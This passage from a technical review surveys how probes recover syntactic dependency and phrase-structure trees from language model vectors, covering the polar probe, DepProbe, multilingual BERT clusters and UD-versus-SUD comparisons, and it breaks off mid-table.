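The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, "cat" and "mouse" are one arc from "chases" and two arcs from each other, so a perfect probe would give the three words the same distances. Hewitt and Manning's second probe, for depth, would identify "chases" as the head of both nouns in either sentence. The dependency trees differ only in their labels, which mark "cat" as the subject (nsubj) and "mouse" as the object (obj) in the first sentence, and the reverse in the second.

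Vigneaux and colleagues score the structural probe separately for each of the 42 relations in their treebank. These scores measure how easily the probe finds, for example, the links between verbs and their subjects, but not whether it can tell relations apart. The probe could find all of these links and still treat them exactly like links to objects.

The difference between two word vectors has both a length and a direction, but the structural probe uses only the length. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the direction encodes the relation's label and which word is the head. They called their method the polar probe, after polar coordinates, which locate a point by a distance and an angle.

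### The polar probe

For an arc from head $i$ to dependent $j$, the polar probe takes the difference vector $s = h_i - h_j$ and maps it to $Bs$ with a single matrix. Training combines two losses. The first is the structural probe's loss, $L_S$, which covers all pairs of words in a sentence. The second covers only words that are linked, and compares their arcs two at a time:

$$L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,s'}\bigl(\cos(Bs,\,Bs') - \delta_{s,s'}\bigr)^2.$$

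$N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\delta_{s,s'}$ is 1 if the two arcs have the same label and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is therefore zero when arcs with the same label all point the same way and arcs with different labels are perpendicular. Training minimises $L_S + \lambda L_A$, with $\lambda$ set to 10.

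Averaging the mapped differences for each label then gives a prototype vector for that label. For a new link, the probe computes the cosine between the link's mapped difference and each prototype, and picks the label whose cosine is furthest from zero. The head is the first word of the subtraction if that cosine is positive and the second if it is negative.

Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) for nsubj and (0, 1) for obj. If "chases" minus "cat" maps to (0.9, 0.1), the cosines are 0.99 and 0.11, so "cat" is the subject of "chases". If "mouse" minus "chases" maps to (0.1, −0.8), the cosines are 0.12 and −0.99, so the label is obj, and the negative sign means "chases" is the head. This rule treats each link separately, so it can give one word two heads, which a dependency tree does not allow.

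### How well the directions separate labels

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on the UD English Web Treebank and tested it on 10,000 arcs from new sentences. They scored the cosines by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that two arcs with the same label have a higher cosine than two arcs with different labels, which is 50% for guessing.

| Vectors | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
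| Raw vectors, without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50% |

The raw vectors do well without any training on labels, probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together. Nearly every det arc runs from a noun to an article or similar word. If nouns occupy one region of the space and articles another, the difference between a noun's vector and an article's points in roughly the same direction in every sentence. The structural probe may score lower because its training does not require it to preserve the directions that separate parts of speech.

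Parts of speech don't distinguish the subject from the object in the cat and mouse example, since both arcs run from a verb to a noun. The two kinds of arc still point in different directions in the polar probe's space, so the probe must pick up more than parts of speech. It is hard to say how much more. The untrained model is a weak control for this because its random vectors don't group words by part of speech either.

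LAS, which requires the right link, head and label, was highest at layer 16 in all three models: 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. BERT-large scored highest even though it has only about 340 million parameters and the other two have seven billion each, probably because it reads in both directions. The other two read from left to right, so in "The cat chases the mouse", any information about how "cat" relates to "chases" has to come from the vector for "chases".

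Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's LAS was around 90% higher than the structural probe's. Its UUAS was about the same, so learning the labels neither helped nor hurt how well it found the links. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the model's own vectors. UD has 37 relation labels, so 128 dimensions are enough to give each label its own perpendicular direction.

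Diego-Simón and colleagues also wrote 100 sentences with nested clauses, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot, the words of the main clause were in nearly the same places with and without the nested clauses.

In a harder test, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the structural and polar probes linked the subject to its verb in 80,000 generated sentences. Accuracy dropped by about 40 percentage points when the two words were three positions apart, although the polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly with distance. When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns.

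"The cats in cities chase the mice" has the same form. It should be one of the harder cases, because the polar probe made more errors when the intervening noun matched the subject in number, as "cities" does. The researchers attribute the errors partly to the training data, in which arcs between neighbouring words are heavily overrepresented. They also suggest that the models themselves may encode such sentences imperfectly.

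### Exact distances rule out exact directions

The polar probe's two losses cannot both be zero on ordinary sentences. This follows from their definitions by a short derivation that has not been published.

In "cats in cities in deserts", one nmod arc runs from "cats" to "cities" and another from "cities" to "deserts". If every nmod arc is the same vector $u$ of length 1, then "cats" minus "deserts" is $2u$, which has a squared length of 4, but the tree distance is 2. In "small grey cats", both adjectives depend on "cats" with the label amod. If every amod arc is the same vector, "small" and "grey" are at the same point, so their distance is 0 instead of 2.

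Let two neighbouring arcs have length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them. The squared distance between their outer words is $2 + 2\cos\theta$ if one arc follows the other down the tree, and $2 - 2\cos\theta$ if both words depend on the same head.

| cos θ | Two arcs in a row | Two dependents of one head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact distances) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (exact directions) | 4 | 0 |

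This conflict also arises between arcs that aren't neighbours. For all squared distances to equal tree distances, every arc in a sentence must be perpendicular to every other, as in Coenen and colleagues' construction, so any sentence that uses a label twice is affected. For example, "The cats in cities chase the mice" has two det arcs. If these are parallel and all other pairs of arcs are perpendicular, the squared distance between the two articles is 2 instead of 4, while the other 20 pairs of words have the correct distances.

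The damage to the recovered tree can be small. Two identical nmod arcs in a row leave the spanning tree intact, since the linked words are at squared distance 1 and the outer words at 4. The two adjectives do cause an error, because they are at distance 0 and the spanning tree therefore links "small" to "grey". This error disappears once the angle between their arcs exceeds 60 degrees, which means a cosine below 0.5.

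Labels can still be readable at such angles. Suppose each arc's vector is the sum of a part shared by all arcs with the same label and a part unique to that arc, so that two arcs with the same label have a cosine of 0.4. Each arc then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63, with its own label's prototype, and can have a cosine of 0 with the others. An approximate code can therefore yield the correct tree and labels even though no exact code exists. This may be how the polar probe matches the structural probe's UUAS. Matching its distance correlation would be harder, because that score covers all pairs of words.

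### DepProbe: labels read from single words

Using separate matrices for links and labels avoids the conflict. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) did this in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, two years before the polar probe. Their DepProbe finds links with a distance matrix like Hewitt and Manning's, and labels with a second matrix that it applies to one word at a time. This works because every word has exactly one incoming arc, so the arc's label can be treated as a property of the word. The second matrix gives each word a probability for each of the 37 labels, including "root".

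DepProbe builds the tree with Prim's algorithm, starting from the word most likely to be the root. Each new word becomes a dependent of the closest word already in the tree and receives its most probable label. All arcs point away from the root, so every word except the root has one head. Choosing the wrong root reverses every arc on the path between it and the true root.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on multilingual BERT in 13 languages, with punctuation included. It averaged 60 LAS and 67 UAS, while a full parser averaged 88 LAS and 91 UAS. Training the parser adjusted 183 million weights, including BERT's own, while training DepProbe adjusted only 127,000. An older probe that takes the heads from word depth scored about 3 points higher than DepProbe on UAS, but it doesn't produce labels. DepProbe's LAS can also help in choosing which of two languages' treebanks to use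 to train a parser for a third language, and would indicate the better choice an estimated 94% of the time.

On the English Web Treebank, DepProbe's second matrix found the right label for 86% of words from layer 7, so BERT's vector for a dependent contains much of the information about its label. This makes the polar probe's results harder to interpret, because the difference between the vectors of a head and its dependent may reflect information about the dependent alone rather than a relation between the two words. A model that processes text from left to right has less of this information when the dependent comes first. At "The cat", for example, it can only predict that "cat" will be a subject.

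### Clusters found without labels

The polar probe and DepProbe learn labels from a treebank, so they can find only distinctions that its annotators made. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) avoided this limitation in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They trained the ordinary structural probe on distances alone, then examined the directions of the arcs in its space.

They first checked whether languages share this space, using multilingual BERT and UD treebanks in 11 languages. The table gives the average UUAS across the languages.

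| Method or training data | Average UUAS |
|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 47.9 |
| BERT with untrained attention layers | 52.9 |
| Probe trained on the best other language | 68.5 |
| Probe trained on the ten other languages | 70.4 |
| Probe trained on all 11 languages | 74.1 |
| Probe trained on the same language | 76.8 |

A probe not trained on a language's trees still recovered far more of them than either baseline. Transfer was weakest for Chinese, where a probe trained on the ten other languages scored 51.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 66.3. Word order seems to matter little, at least for adjectives. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, and probes trained on languages that mostly use one order found both kinds of French adjective about equally well. Chi and colleagues could not rule out that some of the transfer comes from word pieces the languages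 share.

They then took 100,000 differences between head and dependent vectors from all 11 languages, in a shared 32-dimensional space, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that draws points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The points formed clusters that largely matched UD labels, and arcs with the same label from different languages fell into the same cluster. Subjects and objects formed separate clusters. However, the clusters differed from UD in several ways.

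| UD treatment | Clusters in multilingual BERT |
|---|---|
| One label for adjectives that modify nouns | Separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun |
| One label for determiners | Definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives apart; definite articles that open a sentence apart again |
| "Not" grouped with other adverbs | Negation in its own cluster |
| Separate labels for direct and indirect objects | One cluster |
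| Separate label for phrases such as "in cities" when they modify a verb | With subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise generally with objects |

Some of these departures are distinctions that linguists make but UD doesn't, such as definite versus indefinite articles. Others follow word order and separate arcs that most linguists would group together. It remains open whether any of these clusters is a real category for the model.

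The clusters are compatible with the structural probe's AUC of 74%, which is lower than that of the raw vectors, because t-SNE shows which arcs are near neighbours, whereas the AUC compares arcs from across the whole space. If determiners form several tight clusters that point in different directions, the plot looks orderly even though many pairs of det arcs have a low cosine. The structural probe's space can therefore contain local groups without having the single direction per label that the polar probe's extra loss produces.

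The plots are weaker evidence than the transfer scores. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot can mislead, and Chi and colleagues compared the clusters with UD only by eye. The pattern disappeared when they replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The main groups remained when they kept t-SNE but first reduced the vectors to 32 dimensions with PCA instead of the probe, so those groups don't depend on the probe. In BERT with untrained attention layers, the clusters mostly grouped arcs that shared a word, such as English "for" or French "pour", and the two languages hardly overlapped.

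*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (2022) found that clusters for the same relation were closer between English and Spanish than between English and Japanese. Across languages, the distance between clusters correlated strongly with an independent measure of how much the grammars differ.

### Sounds, meanings and the course of training

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) applied the structural probe to vowels and nouns as well as syntax. For vowels, the distance was the number of articulatory features, such as tongue height, on which two sounds differ. For nouns, it was the number of steps between their meanings in WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. For syntax, it was the usual tree distance. The team probed text models and Wav2Vec 2.0,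 a speech model that learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio.

| Structure | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Pythia-1.4B (text) | Llama-2-13B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.75 | – | – |
| Noun meanings | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Syntax | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The scores are rank correlations between true and predicted distances. An untrained speech model reached only 0.2 for vowels. The speech model's score for noun meanings is mostly an effect of sound, because nouns that are close in WordNet can share a word, such as "dog" and "hunting dog". Models trained on music or environmental sounds scored about as well.

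These models also scored fairly high for syntax, even though they had only picked up which words are close together in the sentence, so the distance correlation can be lenient. Orhan and colleagues compared the predicted distances with those in the true tree and in a chain that joins each word to the next. The chain fitted these models about as well as the true tree did, and the true tree fitted better only for the models trained on English speech. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) also reports that the true tree fitted better for several speech models, while the chain fitted better for a model trained on non-speech sounds.

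Orhan and colleagues also probed versions of the speech model saved at different points in its training. Vowel structure appeared first, then a partial structure for noun meanings, then syntax, and each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before. This order resembles that of children, but where meaning belongs in it is uncertain because the speech model learned so little about meaning. Vowel structure emerged after about a billion words, including repetitions, while a child hears about ten million in the first year.

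Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) extended the polar probe from grammar to meaning in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They gave Llama-3-8B short descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps and other structures, with sentences such as "The ball is left of the plane". They then listed the objects or people in a fixed order and read the vectors from that list, so that closeness in the description could not reveal the relations. In the middle layers, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for distances and 0.5 to 0.7 for types of relation. Both correlations were close to zero in an untrained model.

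Diego-Simón and colleagues used ordinary rather than squared distances, and trained the probe to reproduce only their order. With ordinary distances, two identical steps in a row have the correct length of 2, but two people with the same relation to a third still end up at the same point. They acknowledge that the probe cannot represent such relations exactly. They gave "sibling of" no direction, because three sisters are all siblings of one another. The probe also had trouble with larger structures, and its score for relation types fell by more than half when they added just two stations to metro maps or two people to descriptions of who helps or follows whom.

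## Phrases read from vectors that stand for single words

The structural probe compares words with other words. This suits dependency trees, but a phrase-structure tree also has nodes for phrases such as "chase the mice", and BERT computes no vectors for those. *Derivational Probing* (2025) acknowledges that the structural probe is limited because distances between words don't capture the nodes above them.

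Dependency trees contain some phrases, since a head and everything below it form a group of words. Under UD, the running sentence has the groups "The cats in cities", "in cities", "the mice" and the whole sentence, but not "The cats" or "chase the mice". Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) counted such groups across the Penn Treebank in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They found that 97% of the groups in the dependency trees are also in the phrase-structure trees, but only 54% of the groups in the phrase-structure trees are in the dependency trees. So even a perfect set of dependency arcs would leave out nearly half of the phrases.

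### Labels for spans and for pairs of words

One solution is to build a phrase vector from word vectors. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) did this in *What do you learn from context?*, using phrases from the OntoNotes corpus. Their probe multiplies each word vector in a phrase by a trained matrix and takes a weighted average of the results, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small network turns the average into a probability for each label, such as noun phrase (NP) or verb phrase (VP). The probe receives no vectors from outside the phrase, so any information about the rest of the sentence must already be in the phrase's word vectors.

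The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ (precision) is the share of predicted labels that are correct and $R$ (recall) is the share of correct labels that the probe predicts. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Network | Vectors without context | Contextual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT (OpenAI's first) | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 68.4 | 86.7 |
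| BERT-large | 69.0 | 87.0 |

Context adds 15 to 20 points, but the task is easier than it looks because the treebank already marks where each phrase begins and ends, and many labels follow from a word or two. A phrase that starts with "in", for example, is very likely a prepositional phrase (PP). Tenney and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's context-free vectors along with those of the two nearest words on either side, and it labelled phrases as well as it did with the full ELMo. Most of what ELMo's context adds to this task therefore comes from nearby words.

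Arps and colleagues trained a linear probe on a task that needs no phrase vector. The probe takes the vectors of any two words and predicts which of 28 labels applies to the lowest phrase that contains both. For "chase" and "mice" the answer is VP, for "The" and "cities" it is NP, and for "cats" and "mice" it is S, the whole sentence. They used 100,000 training pairs from the Penn Treebank, with extra examples of rare labels because the lowest phrase containing two random words is usually near the top of the tree.

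With vectors from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure, the probe was right for 84.4% of pairs. It reached about 58% with a BERT with random weights. The left word alone gave 66.5% and the right word alone 40.8%, which makes sense in English because the left word is usually closer to the shared phrase node. The 84.4% comes from placing the two vectors end to end. Averaging them gave only 63.9%, less than the left word alone, because an average loses the order of the words and large values of opposite sign cancel.

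The same idea yields complete trees if one applies it to neighbouring words. In the running sentence, the six pairs of neighbours share these phrases, with S as level 1:

| Neighbours | Lowest shared phrase | Level | Change from previous pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, cats | NP | 3 | – |
| cats, in | NP | 2 | −1 |
| in, cities | PP | 3 | +1 |
| cities, chase | S | 1 | −2 |
| chase, the | VP | 2 | +1 |
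| the, mice | NP | 3 | +1 |

This table and a note that "cities" is a noun phrase by itself are enough to rebuild the tree. Arps and colleagues trained three linear classifiers, one for the shared label, one for the change of level and one for single-word phrases. They scored the resulting trees by labelled F1, which counts a phrase as correct only if its words and its label both match the treebank.

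| Network | Original sentences | Two thirds of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.6 | 72.8 |
| XLNet | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| BERT | 80.4 | 69.6 |
| BERT with random weights | 51.4 | 44.7 |

The last column shows whether the probe relies on meaning. Arps and colleagues replaced words with others that occur in the same grammatical surroundings, producing sentences such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills", and then trained and tested the classifiers on them. RoBERTa lost 10 points, but its lead over the random network shrank only from 31 points to 28, so most of the benefit of RoBERTa's training doesn't depend on sensible meanings. Some of the loss may come from replacements that broke the grammar, as in "did rejected".

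Different networks can produce different trees for the same sentence. RoBERTa's trees had an F1 of 81.8 against XLNet's, so the two sets differed from each other about as much as each differed from the treebank. Randomness in training the classifiers explains little of this difference, since two runs on RoBERTa produced trees with an F1 of 96.3 against each other.

A random network's score is a useful lower limit for such results. *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (2023), which encodes trees in a similar way, adds an upper limit by training the whole network along with the probe.

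### Cutting a sentence where neighbours differ

All of these probes learn from gold trees. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked whether phrases can be found without such training. Their method measures how much each word's vector differs from the next word's, cuts the sentence at the largest difference, and repeats this within each part until only single words remain.

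Suppose the differences in the running sentence are as follows (the numbers are invented):

```
The 0.2 cats 0.6 in 0.3 cities 0.9 chase 0.5 the 0.1 mice
```

The largest difference, 0.9, is between "cities" and "chase", so the first cut separates "The cats in cities" from "chase the mice". The next cuts separate "The cats" from "in cities", at 0.6, and "chase" from "the mice", at 0.5. The resulting tree has all the right groups but no labels. If the difference between "cities" and "chase" were 0.4, the first cut would come after "cats", and the tree would contain neither the full subject nor the verb phrase.

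Kim and colleagues measured the differences by comparing either the words' vectors or their attention distributions, which record how much weight a word gives to each word in the sentence. The second method assumes that words in the same phrase attend to similar words. It gave the best results for seven of the eight networks they tested, so their scores are only partly evidence about word vectors.

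The best network, XLNet-base, reached an unlabelled F1 of 40.1 on the Penn Treebank's test section, compared with about 20 for the same network with random weights. A right-branching baseline, which splits off the first word, then the second, and so on, regardless of what the words are, scored 39.4 because English phrases tend to branch to the right. For the running sentence, the baseline tree contains the correct phrases "chase the mice" and "the mice", but also the incorrect phrase "cats in cities chase the mice".

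Although the totals are close, XLNet's trees are very different from the baseline's. XLNet recovers 56% of noun phrases and 26% of verb phrases, while the baseline recovers 24% and 71%. When Kim and colleagues added a bonus for early cuts, which pushes the trees to branch right, XLNet's score rose to 48.3. They infer that the networks don't properly capture English's tendency to branch right, at least in a form their method can detect. The best system they list that was designed to learn grammar from raw text scored 55.2.

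The method also depends partly on treebanks. Kim and colleagues used gold trees from a validation section to choose the layer, the attention head and the measure of difference. They then trained a linear map on gold trees to predict the cuts from word vectors. XLNet's score rose to 65.1 with vectors from its seventh layer, so the vectors contain far more phrase structure than the raw differences between them indicate. But the same training on a random network gave 41.2, slightly more than XLNet's best score without the training.

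### Hiding and swapping words

Another way to find phrases without a probe is to hide words and measure how the vectors change, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) do with BERT in *Perturbed Masking*. To measure how much "cats" affects "chase", they first hide "chase" and record BERT's vector at that position. They then hide "cats" as well and record the vector again. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of "cats" on "chase". Repeating this for every ordered pair of words in a seven-word sentence gives 42 impacts.

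To build a tree, the method cuts the sentence where words' average impact on each other is high within each part and low between the parts. In "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", for example, "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but "media", which is in the same smaller phrase as "transitions", has a much greater impact on it.

On the same test section of the Penn Treebank, the method scored an F1 of 42.1, against 39.8 for right-branching trees. About one point of the method's score comes from a preference for right-branching trees, which Wu and colleagues built into the cutting procedure to match earlier systems. The table compares the two untrained methods by the share of each type of phrase they find. "Subordinate clauses" are those the treebank labels SBAR, such as "because dogs bark".

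| Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between neighbours (XLNet-base) | 40.1 | 56% | 26% | 35% |
| Right-branching, as scored by Kim and colleagues | 39.4 | 24% | 71% | 68% |
| Impact of hidden words (BERT-base) | 42.1 | 45% | 47% | 52% |
| Right-branching, as scored by Wu and colleagues | 39.8 | 25% | 72% | 69% |

Impact is an imperfect guide to phrases because words also depend on each other across phrase boundaries. "Cats" determines whether the verb is "chase" or "chases", so hiding it should affect BERT's prediction of the verb, but the correct first cut separates the two words. The impacts probably reflect a mix of phrase structure, dependencies and meaning, which may be one reason the trees beat the baseline by so little.

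*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) measures how a network's vectors change when rearranging a sentence's words keeps phrases intact and when it breaks them up. One experiment swaps two adjacent words. Swapping "the" and "mice" leaves both words inside their noun phrase, while swapping "cities" and "chase" breaks up the subject and the verb phrase. Another experiment swaps longer stretches of words that do or don't form phrases, and a third shuffles chunks of various sizes. The results suggest that transformers become sensitive to larger parts of the sentence from layer to layer, and that phrase structure plays a role in this. Because the phrases don't have to form a complete tree, this method can detect partial sensitivity to phrase structure that a method scored on whole trees might miss.

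### Phrases that depend little on their surroundings

A network could also process sentences in a tree-like way without following the linguist's tree. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) looks for such trees. In a strictly tree-structured network, the vector for "the mice" would depend only on "the" and "mice", so it would be the same after "chase" as after "feed". In a transformer, however, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the sentence. The tree that best fits a transformer's behaviour is then the one whose phrase vectors depend least on the surrounding words.

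There are 132 ways to divide a seven-word sentence repeatedly into two parts. For the running sentence, a tree containing "the mice" should do well on this criterion if BERT treats those words as a unit, while one containing "cities chase" should do badly because the contribution of those two words depends heavily on the words around them. The method uses no trained probe or gold trees, and its score sets a limit on how closely any tree-structured network could imitate the transformer.

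Murty and colleagues applied it to transformers trained on three tasks. The networks became more tree-like during training, and in some cases the best-fitting trees were the same as those of parsers trained on treebanks. More tree-like networks also generalised better to new combinations of familiar parts. This connects the trees to what the networks can do, which a probe's accuracy alone doesn't. But a good fit to some tree is only correlated with better generalisation, and there are reasons for a network that handles ordinary language not to be perfectly tree-like. For example, it needs the surrounding words to tell whether "chase" is a noun or a verb.

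### A whole tree in one vector

All these methods spread a sentence's structure over several word vectors. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described how a single vector can hold a whole tree. His tensor product representation gives each word a vector, called a filler, and each position in the tree another vector, called a role. It multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role and adds up the results for all words:

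$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i.$$

Take the phrase "the mice", with invented fillers (1, 2) for "the" and (3, 1) for "mice". Let the role for the left branch be (0.6, 0.8) and the role for the right branch (0.8, −0.6). Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

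Written as one vector, the matrix is (3, −1, 2, 1). Each of the four numbers depends on both words, but both words can be recovered. To find the word on the left, one takes the dot product of each row of the matrix with the left role. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the filler for "the". The recovery is exact because the two roles have length 1 and are perpendicular. Adding the fillers without the roles would give (4, 3) for both "the mice" and "mice the", so the order would be lost.

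For larger trees, a word's role is the product of the vectors for the steps that lead to it. "Chase" is the left branch of the right branch of the sentence, so its role is the product of two step vectors and has four numbers. Each further step doubles the size. If fillers have 768 numbers, as in BERT-base, a word at depth $d$ needs $768\times 2^d$ numbers, or 6,144 at depth 3 and 786,432 at depth 10. The running example has words at depths 2 and 3 (if we ignore the extra node above "cities"), and storing each depth separately takes 9,216 numbers.

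Each BERT-base vector has 768 numbers, so it could hold such a representation only if the fillers were much shorter, or if the roles overlapped, which would make the recovered words less exact. The polar probe needs only 128 dimensions because it spreads the tree over the vectors of all the words.

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019) tested whether trained networks construct such sums. They took networks that turn a whole sequence into one vector, and trained fillers and roles so that the sum of their products, after a linear map, came as close as possible to that vector. The sums matched the vectors very closely for recurrent networks trained to reproduce digit sequences. For four encoders trained on natural sentences, a bag of words, which gives every word the same role, already accounted for most of each vector, and roles based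 on position or on trees improved the fit only slightly.

A network can therefore learn this kind of code when its task requires exact positions. The tasks the sentence encoders were trained on may not have required much structure. The result doesn't apply directly to BERT, which keeps a separate vector for every word and doesn't have to compress the sentence into one.

### Small units before large ones

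If networks do build up phrases, they might start with small ones and combine them, or start with the outline of the sentence and fill in the details. *Derivational Probing* uses the structural probe to test which order they follow. It divides each dependency tree into the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, called the macro-structure, and the links inside each dependent phrase, called micro-structures. In the running sentence, the macro-structure links "chase" to "cats" and "mice", while the links among "The", "cats", "in" and "cities" form the subject's micro-structure.

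The researchers used 50,000 single-clause English sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged every word's vectors from the bottom of the network up to that layer, with trained weights, and fitted a probe to the averages. They then computed UUAS, the share of links recovered, separately for each structure. If $S(\ell)$ is this score and $L$ the number of layers, the expected layer is

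$$E=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\bigl(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\bigr)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\bigr)}.$$

The expected layer is the average layer at which the score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. Suppose the score for a subject phrase is 50 at layer 0 and then 70, 80 and 80 at layers 1 to 3. The gains are 20, 10 and 0, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3. If the score for the macro-structure is 40 at layer 0 and then 45, 60 and 80, its expected layer is about 2.4.

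In both sizes of BERT, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence patterns tested, such as subject-verb-object. The researchers call this a bottom-up order. In GPT-2, the expected layers for small and large structures were close together.

Another possible explanation for the order in BERT is that the network needs more layers to connect distant words, whatever their place in the tree. Links to the main verb tend to be longer than links inside a phrase. For example, "cats" is three positions from "chase" but next to "The". The measure also tracks when a probe becomes able to read a link, which need not be when the network first combines the words.

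The researchers also tested whether it matters at which layer the macro-structure appears, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, the macro-structure tended to appear unusually early in BERT-base and unusually late in BERT-large. The researchers suggest that there is a best range of layers for connecting the subject to the verb. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because there were only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

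## Why dependency trees are the usual choice, and whether models fit one better

Dependency trees are easier to compare with a network's vectors than phrase-structure trees because every node in a dependency tree is a word and so has its own vector. *Parallel Trees* (Alzetta, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that dependency trees generally have about half as many nodes as phrase-structure trees.

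Many phrase-structure treebanks also contain empty nodes, which stand for words that aren't in the sentence. In "Which mice do the cats chase?", the Penn Treebank puts an empty node after "chase", where the object would normally be. The Spanish sentence "Duermen" ("They are sleeping") has no subject pronoun, so a phrase-structure tree in AnCora, a treebank of Spanish and Catalan, would include an empty node for the subject. A network has no vectors for these nodes, and dependency trees typically omit them.

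Dependency treebanks also cover many more languages. *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* uses UD trees for Skolt Sami, Guajajara and K'iche', but its phrase-structure trees all come from languages with relatively rich digital resources. Alzetta and colleagues looked for freely accessible treebanks with both kinds of tree for the same sentences and ended up with ten languages, five of them Romance. UD uses one annotation scheme for all languages, while phrase-structure treebanks follow different conventions. In the French Treebank, for example, a verb's phrase contains the verb and words such as auxiliaries but not the object, so the French for "chase the mice" is not a single phrase.

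These reasons are practical and aren't evidence of how a network organises a sentence. To find out, researchers have fitted the same probe to several annotation schemes and compared the scores. If the probe recovers scheme A's trees more accurately than scheme B's, they infer that the network's own structure is closer to A. This inference holds only if the two scores are comparable, scheme A's trees are no easier to predict in general, and the probe doesn't favour their shape.

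### The same sentences in UD and SUD

The best-known comparison is between two kinds of dependency tree: UD, with its content-word heads, and SUD, in which function words are often heads. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", the longest path down from the root is:

```
UD    chased → room → the
SUD   has → chased → from → room → the
```

The height of a tree is the number of arcs on this path, so the UD tree has height 2 and the SUD tree has height 4. In the UD tree, "has" is a leaf below "chased", and "from" is a leaf below "room". SUD trees are taller, but their arcs tend to span fewer word positions. UD connects "chased" to "room" with one arc spanning five positions, while SUD connects them through "from", with an arc of three positions followed by one of two.

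Finnish shows the reason for UD's rule. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, compare "the dog chased the cat from the room" with the Finnish "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta", where the ending of "huoneesta" means "from". Under UD, the verb has a direct arc to the word for "room" in both languages, so the trees look alike. SUD highlights the difference between the English preposition and the Finnish ending.

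In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Artur Kulmizev and three colleagues tested whether UD or SUD fits multilingual BERT and ELMo better in 13 languages, using UD treebanks and their SUD conversions. For each layer, they trained Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes and combined their predictions into a directed tree. Their algorithm picks the tree with the smallest total predicted distance in which every arc runs from a word with a smaller predicted depth to one with a larger predicted depth. They scored the resulting trees by UAS.

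On average, BERT's vectors gave better trees for UD from layer 3 onwards. UD's lead was 3 points at layer 7, and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. UD also led with ELMo, starting in its second LSTM layer. The difference was statistically significant for the weighted averages of both models. It stayed almost the same when the researchers cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest one, so the amount of training data doesn't explain it.

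The results differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The table lists the nine languages whose results Kulmizev and colleagues single out, ordered by how much taller the SUD trees are.

| Language | Share of prepositions and postpositions | Average height, UD | Average height, SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.4 | 8.2 | UD, by 10 points or more |
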